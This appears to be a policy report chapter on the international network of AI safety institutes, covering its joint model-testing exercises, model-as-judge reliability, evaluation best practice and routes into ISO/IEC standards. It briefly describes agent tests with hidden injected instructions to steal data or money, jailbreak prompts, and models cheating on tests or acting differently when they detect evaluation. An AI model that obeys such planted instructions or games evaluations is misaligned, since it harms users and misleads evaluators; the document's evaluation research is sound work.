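Part 8 is still worth finishing because many companies use chatbots, and laboratories that test agents also need sound rules for sampling, grading and reporting. ISO and IEC should probably standardise those rules, while institutes and benchmark developers update the tests. SC 42 could also add a part on agents, starting from IMDA's new kit, but even if the proposal ballot began in early 2027, the 36-month limit would allow work on that part to run into 2030.

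## What the network of institutes has tested and agreed

The joint testing exercises that Singapore cited in its proposal for TS 42119-8 came from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). The Network has published three such exercises and, in 2026, two agreed texts on how to run evaluations. The exercises offer some evidence on whether laboratories in different countries can get similar results. In the best-documented exercise, three institutes got similar results on a simple test, but only after they had shared their code and read each other's logs.

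### From the Statement of Intent to ten members

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after leaders issued the Seoul Statement of Intent (2024). In the Network's *Mission Statement* (2024), they said they were "affirming and building on" that statement. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Statement of Intent but are not separate members. Kenya, which took part only in the ministers' session in Seoul, is the one African member.

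The institutes set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. They planned to build common best practices for testing, possibly through joint exercises, and to find shared ways of interpreting the results. They wrote of "interoperable principles and best practices" and did not repeat the leaders' intention to promote international standards.

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The membership stayed the same, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British government presented the work as a way to build public trust in AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American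 institute, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation was meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The same test method could serve both purposes, but the members may find it harder to agree on what to test next.

### One model in three laboratories

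The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024, before the launch. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks:

- GSM8K contains mathematical word problems for schoolchildren.
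- SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents something.
- MMMLU tests the model's abilities in fourteen languages.

The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but this did not matter much because they wanted to try out testing together. Their experts met every week and used two testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

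On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans even used the same examples. Their first results still differed by 6.5 percentage points:

| Institute | GSM8K at first (% correct) | GSM8K after debugging (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
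| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes shared their code and output logs to find the cause. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs used different rules to extract the final answer. A low limit can cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer, and a program that extracts the wrong part of the output can mark a correct answer as wrong. Singapore's corrected score for the same model was 6.3 percentage points higher, or about 83 of the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set.

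The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the British and American scores is about twice its standard error, so chance may not fully explain it. The British institute apparently used different solved examples, which is one possible cause.

On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes wrote different prompts on purpose. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The scores, which penalise missing and extra words, ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, a difference that debugging cannot remove because no institute made a mistake.

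Only the American institute ran MMMLU, so the test provides no information about reproducibility. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

### Ten languages and a model as judge

Singapore and Japan led the language part of the next exercise, which the Network summarised in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts, 400 of them from the MLCommons benchmark AILuminate. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, in which a user tries to override a model's safeguards. The institutes translated more than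 6,000 prompts in total, though some languages received only part of the set.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third model rated whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then reviewed its ratings. The reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's acceptable. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaking.

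The comparison between the model grader and the human graders is more useful for a standard. They disagreed on 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu, 10.6 per cent in Mandarin and smaller shares in the other languages. The disagreements most often involved answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The model grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it.

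Japan's institute published figures that show how much this can change a score. Among 400 answers from one model, the judge marked 41 as unacceptable and the humans marked 81. For the other model, the judge marked 11 and the humans 30. The humans agreed with all of the judge's rejections, but the judge missed 59 of the 111 answers they considered unacceptable. A laboratory that relied on the judge would have reported unsafe answer rates of about 10 and 3 per cent, instead of about 20 and 8 per cent. The human reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so a blind review might have found more disagreement.

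Human graders were not fully consistent either. South Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they looked at an answer again. A French annotator decided that a list of ways to disable copyright protection was detailed enough to be harmful, while an English annotator accepted a similar list. The disagreement rate also needs a clear definition. The overall rate for French was 8.3 per cent, yet France's institute found that the judge and the humans agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. They disagreed more often about whether an answer counted as a refusal, so the overall rate probably combines both kinds of disagreement.

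Translation can change the test as well. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not describe an infringement under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016. A Malay translation changed "forge" handwriting to "copy" handwriting, which sounds harmless.

Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected scores, but the main results come from a single run by Singapore in each language. The exercise is therefore better evidence of whether human and model graders agree than of whether two laboratories would get the same final score.

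The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarises a second part on cybersecurity, led by the British institute. This part tested Mistral Large on a French benchmark and on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each task. Japan and South Korea translated the material. The institutes had agreed on all the prompts in advance, which they found saved much of the reconciliation work the pilot had required.

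### Agents and faulty tasks

The Network published its exercise on AI agents in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. The United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cybersecurity.

Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that the agents could do no real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the agent had to notice a risk by itself, for example when several recipients had the same name. Human graders gave one agent an average pass rate of about 46 per cent and the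 other about 23 per cent.

These rates measure skill as well as safety. An agent could fail by helping with a fraud, refusing a harmless task or being unable to use a tool. Canada's institute found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. It concluded that they were less able to carry out the Farsi instructions, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

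Two models acted as judges this time, and they did worse than the judge of chatbot answers. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The chapters also differ on one agent's pass rate in English, which is 57.1 per cent in the chapter on Farsi and 60 per cent in the chapter on French, perhaps because the two institutes excluded different tasks.

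In a separate test with 12 realistic tasks, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and its South Korean counterpart found that agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle data along the way, so a grader also has to look at the steps an agent takes.

For cybersecurity, the British institute, the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models on Cybench and on 79 easier challenges from the Intercode benchmark. They began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task, then each changed different settings. The choice of benchmark affected success by far the most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had little effect, because the agents usually found another way to do the same thing. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process also made almost no difference.

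Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for only one of the two models. That model's average Intercode score fell by about 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The other model had additional settings that already limited randomness. A standard that fixed the temperature but not those settings would therefore treat the two models differently. Seah and colleagues accidentally swap the two models in their summary of the findings. A round of comments on a committee draft would probably catch such an error.

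The institutes also found faults in the tests. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of technical trouble in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. One task mentioned a file called encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed because of it. In another, both agents failed all ten times after they could not download a file that a person could open in a browser. If every laboratory used the same faulty task, they would all get similar but wrong results, and someone would have to read the transcripts to notice.

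### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three joint exercises and found no exercise after them. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent tests, but nothing in the published record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain the division of work. The records do not show whether the two countries chose these roles.

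In the agent tests, the model judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that no Indian institute belongs to the Network and that the scoring tools for Kiswahili came from outside Kenya. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least part of an exercise. This would also help with standards, because an institute that only writes tasks or grades answers cannot check whether it would get the same scores as the others.

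### What the exercises show about reproducibility

Measurement specialists call a test repeatable if one laboratory gets similar results when it reruns the test under the same conditions, and reproducible if other laboratories, with their own staff and equipment, also get similar results. The Network has a fair amount of evidence on repeatability. In the cybersecurity tests of agents, for example, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and changed little after that.

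The pilot's GSM8K scores are still the clearest evidence on reproducibility. When three expert teams first tried to follow the same method, their scores differed by up to 6.5 points. After the teams compared their code, the corrected scores differed by at most 1.6 points. A company that buys a standard normally has only the text, so it is in the same position as the teams before they compared code. This was also an easy case, because each question had one correct number and no judge had to interpret the answer.

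To test a draft standard properly, several laboratories would have to work from the text alone and submit their results before discussing them. The organisers would then calculate how much of the variation in results came from differences between laboratories. Models with downloadable weights suit such a study because every laboratory can run the same version, whereas a company may change a model it offers online. Time spent on such comparisons does not count towards the 36-month limit.

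### The consensus of February 2026

After the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. According to these, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose
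- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings easy to understand
- include estimates of uncertainty and use realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points match lessons from the joint exercises. But because they are principles, two laboratories could agree with all eight and still test in very different ways.

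The five open questions show more clearly how far the members are from a standard. They include whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how harm could occur, what evaluators should do first when money is short, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. The members also thought report templates could be useful but could not agree on how flexible these should be.

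The last open question was how much to publish. If an institute releases every prompt from a test of dangerous biological knowledge, others can repeat the test, but the prompts could help someone cause harm, and developers might train their models on them. A standard for such tests may have to let accredited laboratories see material withheld from the public.

NIST said the consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts, including its draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. The members later published articles on three of the five questions but did not announce a common position. Singapore wrote about testing systems, Canada about what to disclose, and France about setting priorities. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive material such as data sets on chemical or biological weapons.

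### The best-practice document of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models for governments or businesses. It covers automated evaluations of language models, in which a program or another model marks the answers, and it assumes evaluators will use existing tests. The Network based it on the draft NIST AI 800-2 and refers readers to that draft for many details.

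Suppose a drug company hires an evaluator to find out which of two models would be the better assistant for its chemists. The evaluator would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Objective.** The evaluator writes down why it is testing, in this case to help the company choose a model.
2. **Construct.** It defines exactly what it wants to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level questions on organic chemistry. It also states what this leaves out, such as practical laboratory skills.
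3. **Choice of test.** It surveys the public benchmarks and reads some of their questions. It avoids tests on which all good models score nearly full marks, and considers whether the models may have seen the answers in training. It also decides whether automatic marking would distort what it wants to measure.
4. **Protocol.** It fixes the questions, prompts, settings and marking rules. Both models must face the same marking rules, but they may get different prompts if the aim is to see the best that each can do.
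5. **Elicitation.** It adjusts the prompts and settings until each model shows the level of ability that the objective calls for.
6. **Running and debugging.** It starts with small trial runs, keeps full logs, and reads transcripts to find errors before and after the main run.

The Network lists several problems to look for in the last step. A model may cheat by searching for the answers online. It may behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. The company hosting the model may be running a weakened version, such as one compressed to save computing power. The Network recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large difference.

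The Network took about 20 months from its launch to publish this document, less than half the time SC 42 needed for TR 5469. But the document did not need a vote of national bodies, and its subject is much narrower.

### Capability elicitation

The Network goes into most detail on capability elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show what it can do. Without it, an evaluator may conclude that a model lacks an ability when the real problem was an unclear prompt. That problem caused the gap between the American and British scores on SQuAD 2.0. In an assessment of dangerous capabilities, mistaking the effect of poor prompting for a lack of ability could be a serious error.

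Too much adjustment creates the opposite problem. An evaluator who keeps changing the prompt until the score improves may end up with a prompt that just happens to suit those questions. The Network calls failing to use separate data one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets that do not overlap: two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final result only.

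Suppose the chemistry test has 100 questions, and the evaluator reserves 25 for the final result. It tries 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 80 per cent. If it broke the rule and tried all 20 on the reserved questions, the best prompt would score about 93 per cent on average through luck, assuming the results were independent. In practice the effect would be smaller, because some questions are hard whatever the prompt. Using the other 75 questions to choose the prompt avoids this bias.

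Testing on fewer questions gives a less precise result. If the model answers 20 of the 25 reserved questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 59 to 93 per cent. With 80 correct answers out of 100, it would run from about 71 to 87 per cent. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more, but it does not give a minimum for the final set.

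### What the document leaves out

The Network excluded several kinds of evaluation:

- tests of AI agents
- red teaming and other tests of safeguards, even when these are automatic
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something, compared with an internet search for example
- assessments that need experts to judge professional work
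- open-world evaluations, an emerging field.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats these limits and notes that the guidance does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results.

As a result, the Network's guidance does not cover most of its joint testing since the pilot. The language exercise tested safeguards, and the one after it tested agents. The guidance also leaves out much of what worried ministers at the AI Seoul Summit. A government would want a human uplift study to find out whether a model would help a terrorist group make a weapon, and a propensity evaluation to find out whether the model tends to deceive people. An automated test of chemistry or biology knowledge gives only indirect evidence on either question.

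Starting with automated tests is practical because they are easy to repeat, new evaluators will probably run them first, and the institutes understand them best. The Network plans more guidance, particularly on agents.

### Which passages could become a standard

ISO and IEC use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The Network mostly uses "should", so a committee would have to rewrite its advice before anyone could claim to comply with it. Some passages would need only small changes, because an auditor could check them against an evaluator's records. Others depend so much on judgement that almost any evaluator could claim to follow them:

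| Advice | Could an auditor check it? | What a standard would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data for tuning separate from the data for the final result | Yes, from the files and logs | A minimum size for the final set |
| Record the model version, provider, code version and settings | Yes | A common format |
| Keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that acts as judge | Yes | How long to keep them, and who may see them |
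| State whether safeguards were on or off, and why | Yes | Little |
| Report uncertainty | Yes | Which sources of variation to include |
| Check a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample | In part | A sample size and a limit on disagreement |
| Balance the number of questions against the cost | Hardly | A target for precision |
| Consider whether the test measures the intended construct | Hardly | The evidence that the evaluator has to provide |

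The judge in the language exercise missed about half of the unacceptable answers in the Japanese sample. Because the Network's advice on judges gives no numbers, an evaluator could check such a judge against human verdicts, record the poor result and keep using the judge without clearly going against the advice.

The three institutes in the pilot could have followed the document and still published different scores for SQuAD 2.0, since the Network allows prompts to vary with the purpose of the test. But the records the document recommends would let a reader see why the scores differed, and would make parsing errors like those on GSM8K easier to find. The document is therefore better suited to a standard on how to conduct and report evaluations than to one meant to guarantee matching scores.

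### Use by standards bodies

None of these documents mentions SC 42 or a national body adopting the Network's texts or using them as a draft. The UK AI Security Institute's account of the Seoul meeting mentions standards bodies only in general terms, among those who need to coordinate. The closest documented link is Singapore's citation of the first two exercises, a year before the Network completed its guidance.

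The two efforts share some material, since the Network refers evaluators to IMDA's Starter Kit in the July document. The working group for TS 42119-8 was still drafting that month, so it could also adopt the Network's advice on separate data sets and record-keeping.

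## Proposals for the institutes' role in standard-setting

The institutes have written testing advice, but no published record shows an ISO working group using the Network's agreed texts. Researchers had suggested ways to connect the institutes' work with ISO's before the Network launched in November 2024. Kristina Fort set out the most detailed plan in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). She compared three groups of countries that could write safety standards for frontier AI and gave the institutes a different job in each.

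### Fort's case for the institutes

Fort gives four reasons for involving the institutes. They employ technical experts who can do the research a standard needs. They are part of governments or backed by them, which gives them credibility and lets them represent the public interest. They already work with one another across borders. They can also bring together companies, universities and other groups at home. The American institute's consortium, for example, had more than 200 member organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

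Fort also hopes the institutes can make up for weaknesses in ISO and IEC, which wait for their members to propose work, often take years to finish it, and sell most of the resulting standards. An institute does not depend on royalties, so it could publish its work for free.

These are reasons to expect that the institutes could help, but they don't show that the institutes had done so. In August 2024, Fort found their involvement in standards "fairly limited". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues more optimistically that the institutes' expertise and funding help make standard-setting better and faster.

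### Three groups of countries

Fort judges each group by three criteria:

- Responsiveness is the ability to write standards quickly and revise them as AI changes.
- Legitimacy depends on whether a broad range of people take part, whether industry dominates the process, and whether the relevant countries endorse the result.
- Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write requirements that are feasible and specific enough to check.

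It is hard to do well on all three, because a process that includes more people usually takes longer.

| Group | Role of the institutes | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | Write standards together | High | Low | High | Processes, measurement and product performance, such as safety thresholds for frontier models |
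| The United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Negotiate standards with a Chinese counterpart | Medium | Medium | High | Processes, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Advise national bodies and supply experts | Low | High | Low | Terminology and interfaces; one example is shared methods for interpretability |

The Seoul signatories are a small group with similar values, so Fort expects them to agree quickly and revise their standards regularly. Other countries, especially China, might reject the group's standards, and ISO and IEC might resent the competition. Fort thinks other countries could still copy the standards, which she calls "the AISI effect", after the Brussels effect, in which European Union rules spread to companies and countries elsewhere. The signatories could also submit their standards to SC 42 later.

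Talks between the United States and China would mainly aim to build trust. A shared standard on incident plans, for example, might set out whom a company must warn, and how soon, when a model causes serious harm. China had no official institute in 2024, so Fort suggests counterparts such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank that tests AI. The other signatories could mediate, but China might not want to join a forum made up mostly of American allies. The talks would need strong political support, and Fort sees American suspicion of China's role in standards as the main obstacle.

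Working through SC 42 would be easiest, because the committee and its rules already exist. In August 2024 it had 39 participating and 26 observing members, and every jurisdiction with an institute except the European Union was a participating member. The institutes would have the least power under this option, since each country's vote belongs to its national body.

Fort's proposal allows governments to work through more than one group. SC 42 could settle the vocabulary while the Seoul signatories worked on thresholds. The institutes would take part in both efforts and keep the results consistent.

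### How well the ratings hold up

The ratings are Fort's own judgements, and she gives no method for scoring them. Some do not follow easily from her arguments. She writes that leaving out most countries "might slightly decrease" the Seoul group's legitimacy, yet she rates its legitimacy low. She rates the legitimacy of talks between the United States and China as medium, although they would probably take place behind closed doors and exclude most other countries, industry and civil society. India and Brazil would have no more say in these talks than under the Seoul plan, though she may give extra weight to agreement between the two leading AI powers.

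The low rating for SC 42's expertise is the easiest to check. Fort gives it because the committee's members are general standards organisations. This is true of the national bodies, which vote, but the experts in the working groups write the drafts. In November 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 13 convenors of SC 42's working groups, from 11 countries. Nine came from the ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration. If those countries have enough experts to earn a high rating as a separate group, they could send the same people to SC 42.

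The backgrounds of Riccardo Mariani, who has worked for Nvidia, and James Gealy, a former spacecraft engineer, also suggest that a low rating is too harsh. However, the list of convenors gives their countries but not their employers, so it does not show how many have tested a frontier model. Fort may well be right that SC 42 has too few people with that experience. The institutes could fix this by sending some of their own staff, so the rating is a better reason to join SC 42 than to avoid it.

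The Network's record partly tests the high rating for the Seoul group's responsiveness, because the two have nearly the same members. The Network took about 20 months from its launch to publish its first guidance, while SC 42 took about 45 months for its overview of AI testing. This supports Fort's prediction, although the Network saved time by leaving out agents and red teaming. But Fort's example of what the Seoul group could do best was setting safety thresholds, and neither of the Network's agreed texts sets one.

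Fort's example for SC 42, interpretability, is also odd, because it would give one of the hardest subjects to the group she rates lowest for expertise. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and Fort reports that NIST thinks it needs more basic science before anyone writes a standard.

### Four routes into ISO

Whichever group writes a text, it becomes an International Standard only through the ISO and IEC procedure. Under the rules that took effect in October 2026, an institute has four main ways to take part:

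| Route | What it requires | What the institute can do | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in a working group | Appointment by a participating national body | Help to write the draft | None in the official timetable, but it may prevent later disputes |
| Advice to a mirror committee | Access to the domestic committee | Influence the country's comments and vote | None directly |
| Liaison status | A suitable multinational organisation and a two-thirds vote of participating members | Comment and send people to working groups, but not vote | None directly |
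| Adoption of a finished text | A published document, a proposer and two successful ballots | Skip the drafting stages | Possibly more than two years |

A national body can appoint an institute's employee to a working group as an expert. The group's convenor can also invite a guest to up to two meetings, which might be enough to present a new test and its results. After that, the guest has to join formally. An appointed expert has to stay active, because ISO/IEC can remove a persistently inactive expert and bar the national body from reappointing that person to the group for a year.

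An institute that advises its country's mirror committee can affect that country's vote without sending anyone abroad. Its evidence would be most useful for an objection, because ISO counts a vote against a proposal only if it comes with a written justification, and a vote against an enquiry draft only if it comes with technical comments. An institute that has tried the proposed test could supply both.

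A category A liaison can take part in all of a committee's work, appoint experts and propose new projects. It must be a non-profit legal entity, have members from around the world or a broad region, and have a process for reaching consensus. Category B is only for intergovernmental organisations that want to follow the work. A category C liaison joins a single working group and cannot lead it or propose projects.

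A national institute would struggle to qualify because it is not a multinational membership organisation. The Network is a better candidate, but Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, described it as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". If that is still true, the Network could not be a category A liaison. It might be able to join the group writing TS 42119-8 under category C, which does not explicitly require a legal entity. The European Union's AI Office can already take part in SC 42's work through the European Commission, which it is part of and which ISO lists as a category A liaison to SC 42.

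ISO and IEC have long had faster routes for documents that another organisation has already written. Under the fast-track procedure, such a text could go straight to the enquiry ballot. For example, ISO/TC 154's *Re-submission of ISO/NP PAS 15000-1 and ISO/NP PAS 15000-2* (2019) recorded the committee's agreement that OASIS, a standards consortium and category A liaison, would submit two drafts this way.

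JTC 1 had a second route, called publicly available specification (PAS) transposition, for organisations it had approved in advance. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (1999) set a target of eleven months for turning such a specification into an International Standard. JTC 1 had 15 approved submitters in October 2023 (Newberry, 2023, *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission*). The *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (ISO/IEC, 2023) still contained both routes, but a single adoption process replaced them in October 2026.

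PAS is also the name of a type of document that ISO and IEC publish themselves, such as ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. A committee can start one by resolution, without the usual proposal ballot, and can publish a finished working draft as a PAS to meet an urgent need. An institute's expert could suggest a PAS for a test method that companies need soon, but it would not be a full International Standard.

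### How SC 42 could adopt the Network's guidance

Suppose BSI, the British national body, wants SC 42 to adopt the Network's *Best Practice* document. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. BSI obtains the Network's consent, settles any copyright and patent questions, and checks that the text does not conflict with an existing International Standard.
2. SC 42's participating members vote for four weeks on whether to begin. Two-thirds of those voting must agree.
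3. All national bodies vote on the text for 12 weeks, under the same two thresholds as for any enquiry draft.
4. If the text passes and no comment requires an immediate change, ISO and IEC publish it.

The two ballots take 16 weeks, and final corrections can take up to six more. With some time for administration, the process might last six or seven months. The Network spent 20 months on the document, so the total would be a little over two years. A normal project can take more than three and a half years from proposal to publication, even without an extension.

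The Network could also apply to SC 42 to become a Recognised Submitter and put forward its own documents. This takes an extra eight-week ballot. The status lasts two years at first, and the submitter normally has to send its first document within six months.

Adoption has other advantages. Unlike an ordinary proposal, it does not require five countries to promise experts. Most of ISO's drafting rules are optional for adopted documents, so the Network would not have to rewrite every "should" to fit them. The Network would also keep the copyright in its original version, which could stay free to read while ISO and IEC sold theirs. That would partly answer Fort's complaint about the price of standards.

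The disadvantage is that countries have to accept the text more or less as it is. If a comment shows that the text needs an immediate technical change, the adoption ends, and the text can continue only through the normal stages, and only if the proposer has allowed for that. The Network's guidance might well run into this problem, because a national body could reasonably insist on a limit to how often a model judge may disagree with human graders.

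### Proposals from IAPS, CSIS and the OECD's policy blog

The other proposals give the institutes a smaller role than Fort does. Adan, Guest and Araujo, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), see the Network as a place where governments can agree on good practice before formal standard-setting begins, rather than as a standard-setting body. They would start with the safety frameworks that AI companies promised in Seoul. The institutes could test which safeguards reduce a risk and develop ways to check that a company follows its own framework.

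Adan, Guest and Araujo would not have the institutes decide how much risk is acceptable, which they consider a matter of values more than evidence. Fort, by contrast, thinks the institutes of the Seoul signatories are well placed to agree on safety thresholds. An evaluation can show how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but not how much help society should tolerate. The IAPS proposal therefore makes more sense for bodies staffed mainly by technical experts. Ministers could still set a limit and ask the institutes to turn it into a test.

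CSIS makes a similar distinction between measuring safety and deciding what level is acceptable. It wants the institutes to agree on definitions and testing methods, so that two governments could measure the rate of unsafe answers in the same way even if one accepted 1 per cent and the other 5 per cent. A company would then not have to prove that its model was safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. CSIS advises the Network to begin with a few projects it can finish, and to avoid repeating the work of ISO and other organisations.

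CSIS suggests that, in the longer term, institutes could do for AI what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does for cars in the United States. The agency crash-tests new car models and gives them up to five stars, which manufacturers use in their advertising. This would be a much bigger job than agreeing on methods, because someone would have to decide what performance earns each star.

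*Safer together*, published on the OECD's policy blog, presents the findings of a report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. It proposes mutual recognition, in which institutes accept the results of one another's tests so that developers do not have to repeat them. The institutes would first need to be confident that they measure the same thing. At first, the three institutes in the Network's pilot did not do so even on an easy mathematics test.

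The blog post is mostly about how to organise the Network. It compares a secretariat that rotates among members, one based permanently in a single country, and one inside an organisation such as the OECD or the United Nations. A rotating secretariat shares power but can lose knowledge at each handover. A permanent national secretariat offers continuity but may favour its host. Placing the secretariat inside an international organisation brings legitimacy but more bureaucracy. IAPS prefers a small secretariat with permanent seats for the best-developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and a few rotating seats.

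Standards work requires someone to apply for liaison status, clear the copyright in a text and keep the text up to date. Each of these tasks would be difficult for an informal network.

Fort's and IAPS's proposals are not fully independent of each other. Fort thanks Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the IAPS proposals, for his mentorship, and the two had also written about the institutes together. Microsoft, which sells AI and would benefit from common tests across countries, supported the CSIS report.

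### Mandates and staff

Most institutes had no formal instruction to work on international standards in 2024. Fort names two bodies that had a standards task. The American institute had to facilitate "the development of trusted standards", and the European Union's AI Office oversaw the European standards meant to support the AI Act. These two bodies are still the clearest cases. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to help industry develop voluntary standards.

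The position of the other institutes is less clear. CSIS found in 2024 that most members of the Network planned to publish standards or guidelines, but an institute can publish guidelines without any role in ISO. Fort thought the British institute, the best-funded of them, would need a new or wider mandate.

A wider mandate matters most for Fort's Seoul plan, in which the institutes would write standards themselves. Advising a mirror committee or lending an expert to a working group is a much smaller role. A country can also give standards work to another agency, as Singapore did when IMDA worked with the national body on TS 42119-8.

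Staff may be a bigger constraint. According to CSIS, the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 employees each in 2024, and typical budgets were around $10 million a year. The British institute had about £50 million. SC 42 had ten working groups in November 2024, so an institute with 25 employees would need 40 per cent of its staff to put one full-time expert in each group. It would do better to choose one or two groups, starting with the one on testing.

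CSIS and the OECD blog post suggest that institutes could specialise. One might follow the work on testing while another covered incident reporting, and they could share what they learned. IAPS adds that joint funding could help members that cannot afford to take part.

### A small club and its rivals

A more serious objection is that a few mostly rich countries would write rules for everyone else. In response, IAPS proposes three levels of membership. Core members would vote, associate members would join working groups without a vote, and observers would contribute to particular projects. China could be an associate, or individual Chinese research centres could be observers. CSIS also favours admitting more countries, but only those that could make a useful contribution. This condition would exclude some of the countries that now have the least influence.

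Fort proposes sending the signatories' standards to SC 42, where many more countries have a vote. The fastest route is adoption, but it lets other countries reject a text while giving them little chance to change it. Adoption therefore suits uncontroversial material, such as what an evaluator should record. For limits on risk, the institutes should offer their text as a working draft and accept the slower procedure, because countries are more likely to use a standard they have helped to write.

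If the institutes wrote their own standards, they could also duplicate the work of SC 42, which is already writing documents on red teaming and chatbot testing. Evaluators would gain little from a competing set of rules. This is a good reason to follow CSIS's advice and have the institutes supply methods and evidence while SC 42 writes the standards.

Companies could gain too much influence over either the standards bodies or the institutes. Fort worries that national bodies with little AI expertise will rely on industry, and sees the institutes as a counterweight. But the institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and critics already consider them too close to the companies. Adan, Guest and Araujo acknowledge this criticism. They would let companies join technical working groups as observers, but keep them out of decisions about the Network's priorities.

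### Political change at home

*Safer together* warned that political shifts could cause institutes to stop working together, which would be damaging if they had come to rely on one another. The United States later did not take part in the Network's July 2025 exercise on agents, and the Network removed "safety" from its name that December. The members have continued to publish joint guidance, but a new government can still change what its institute works on or close it.

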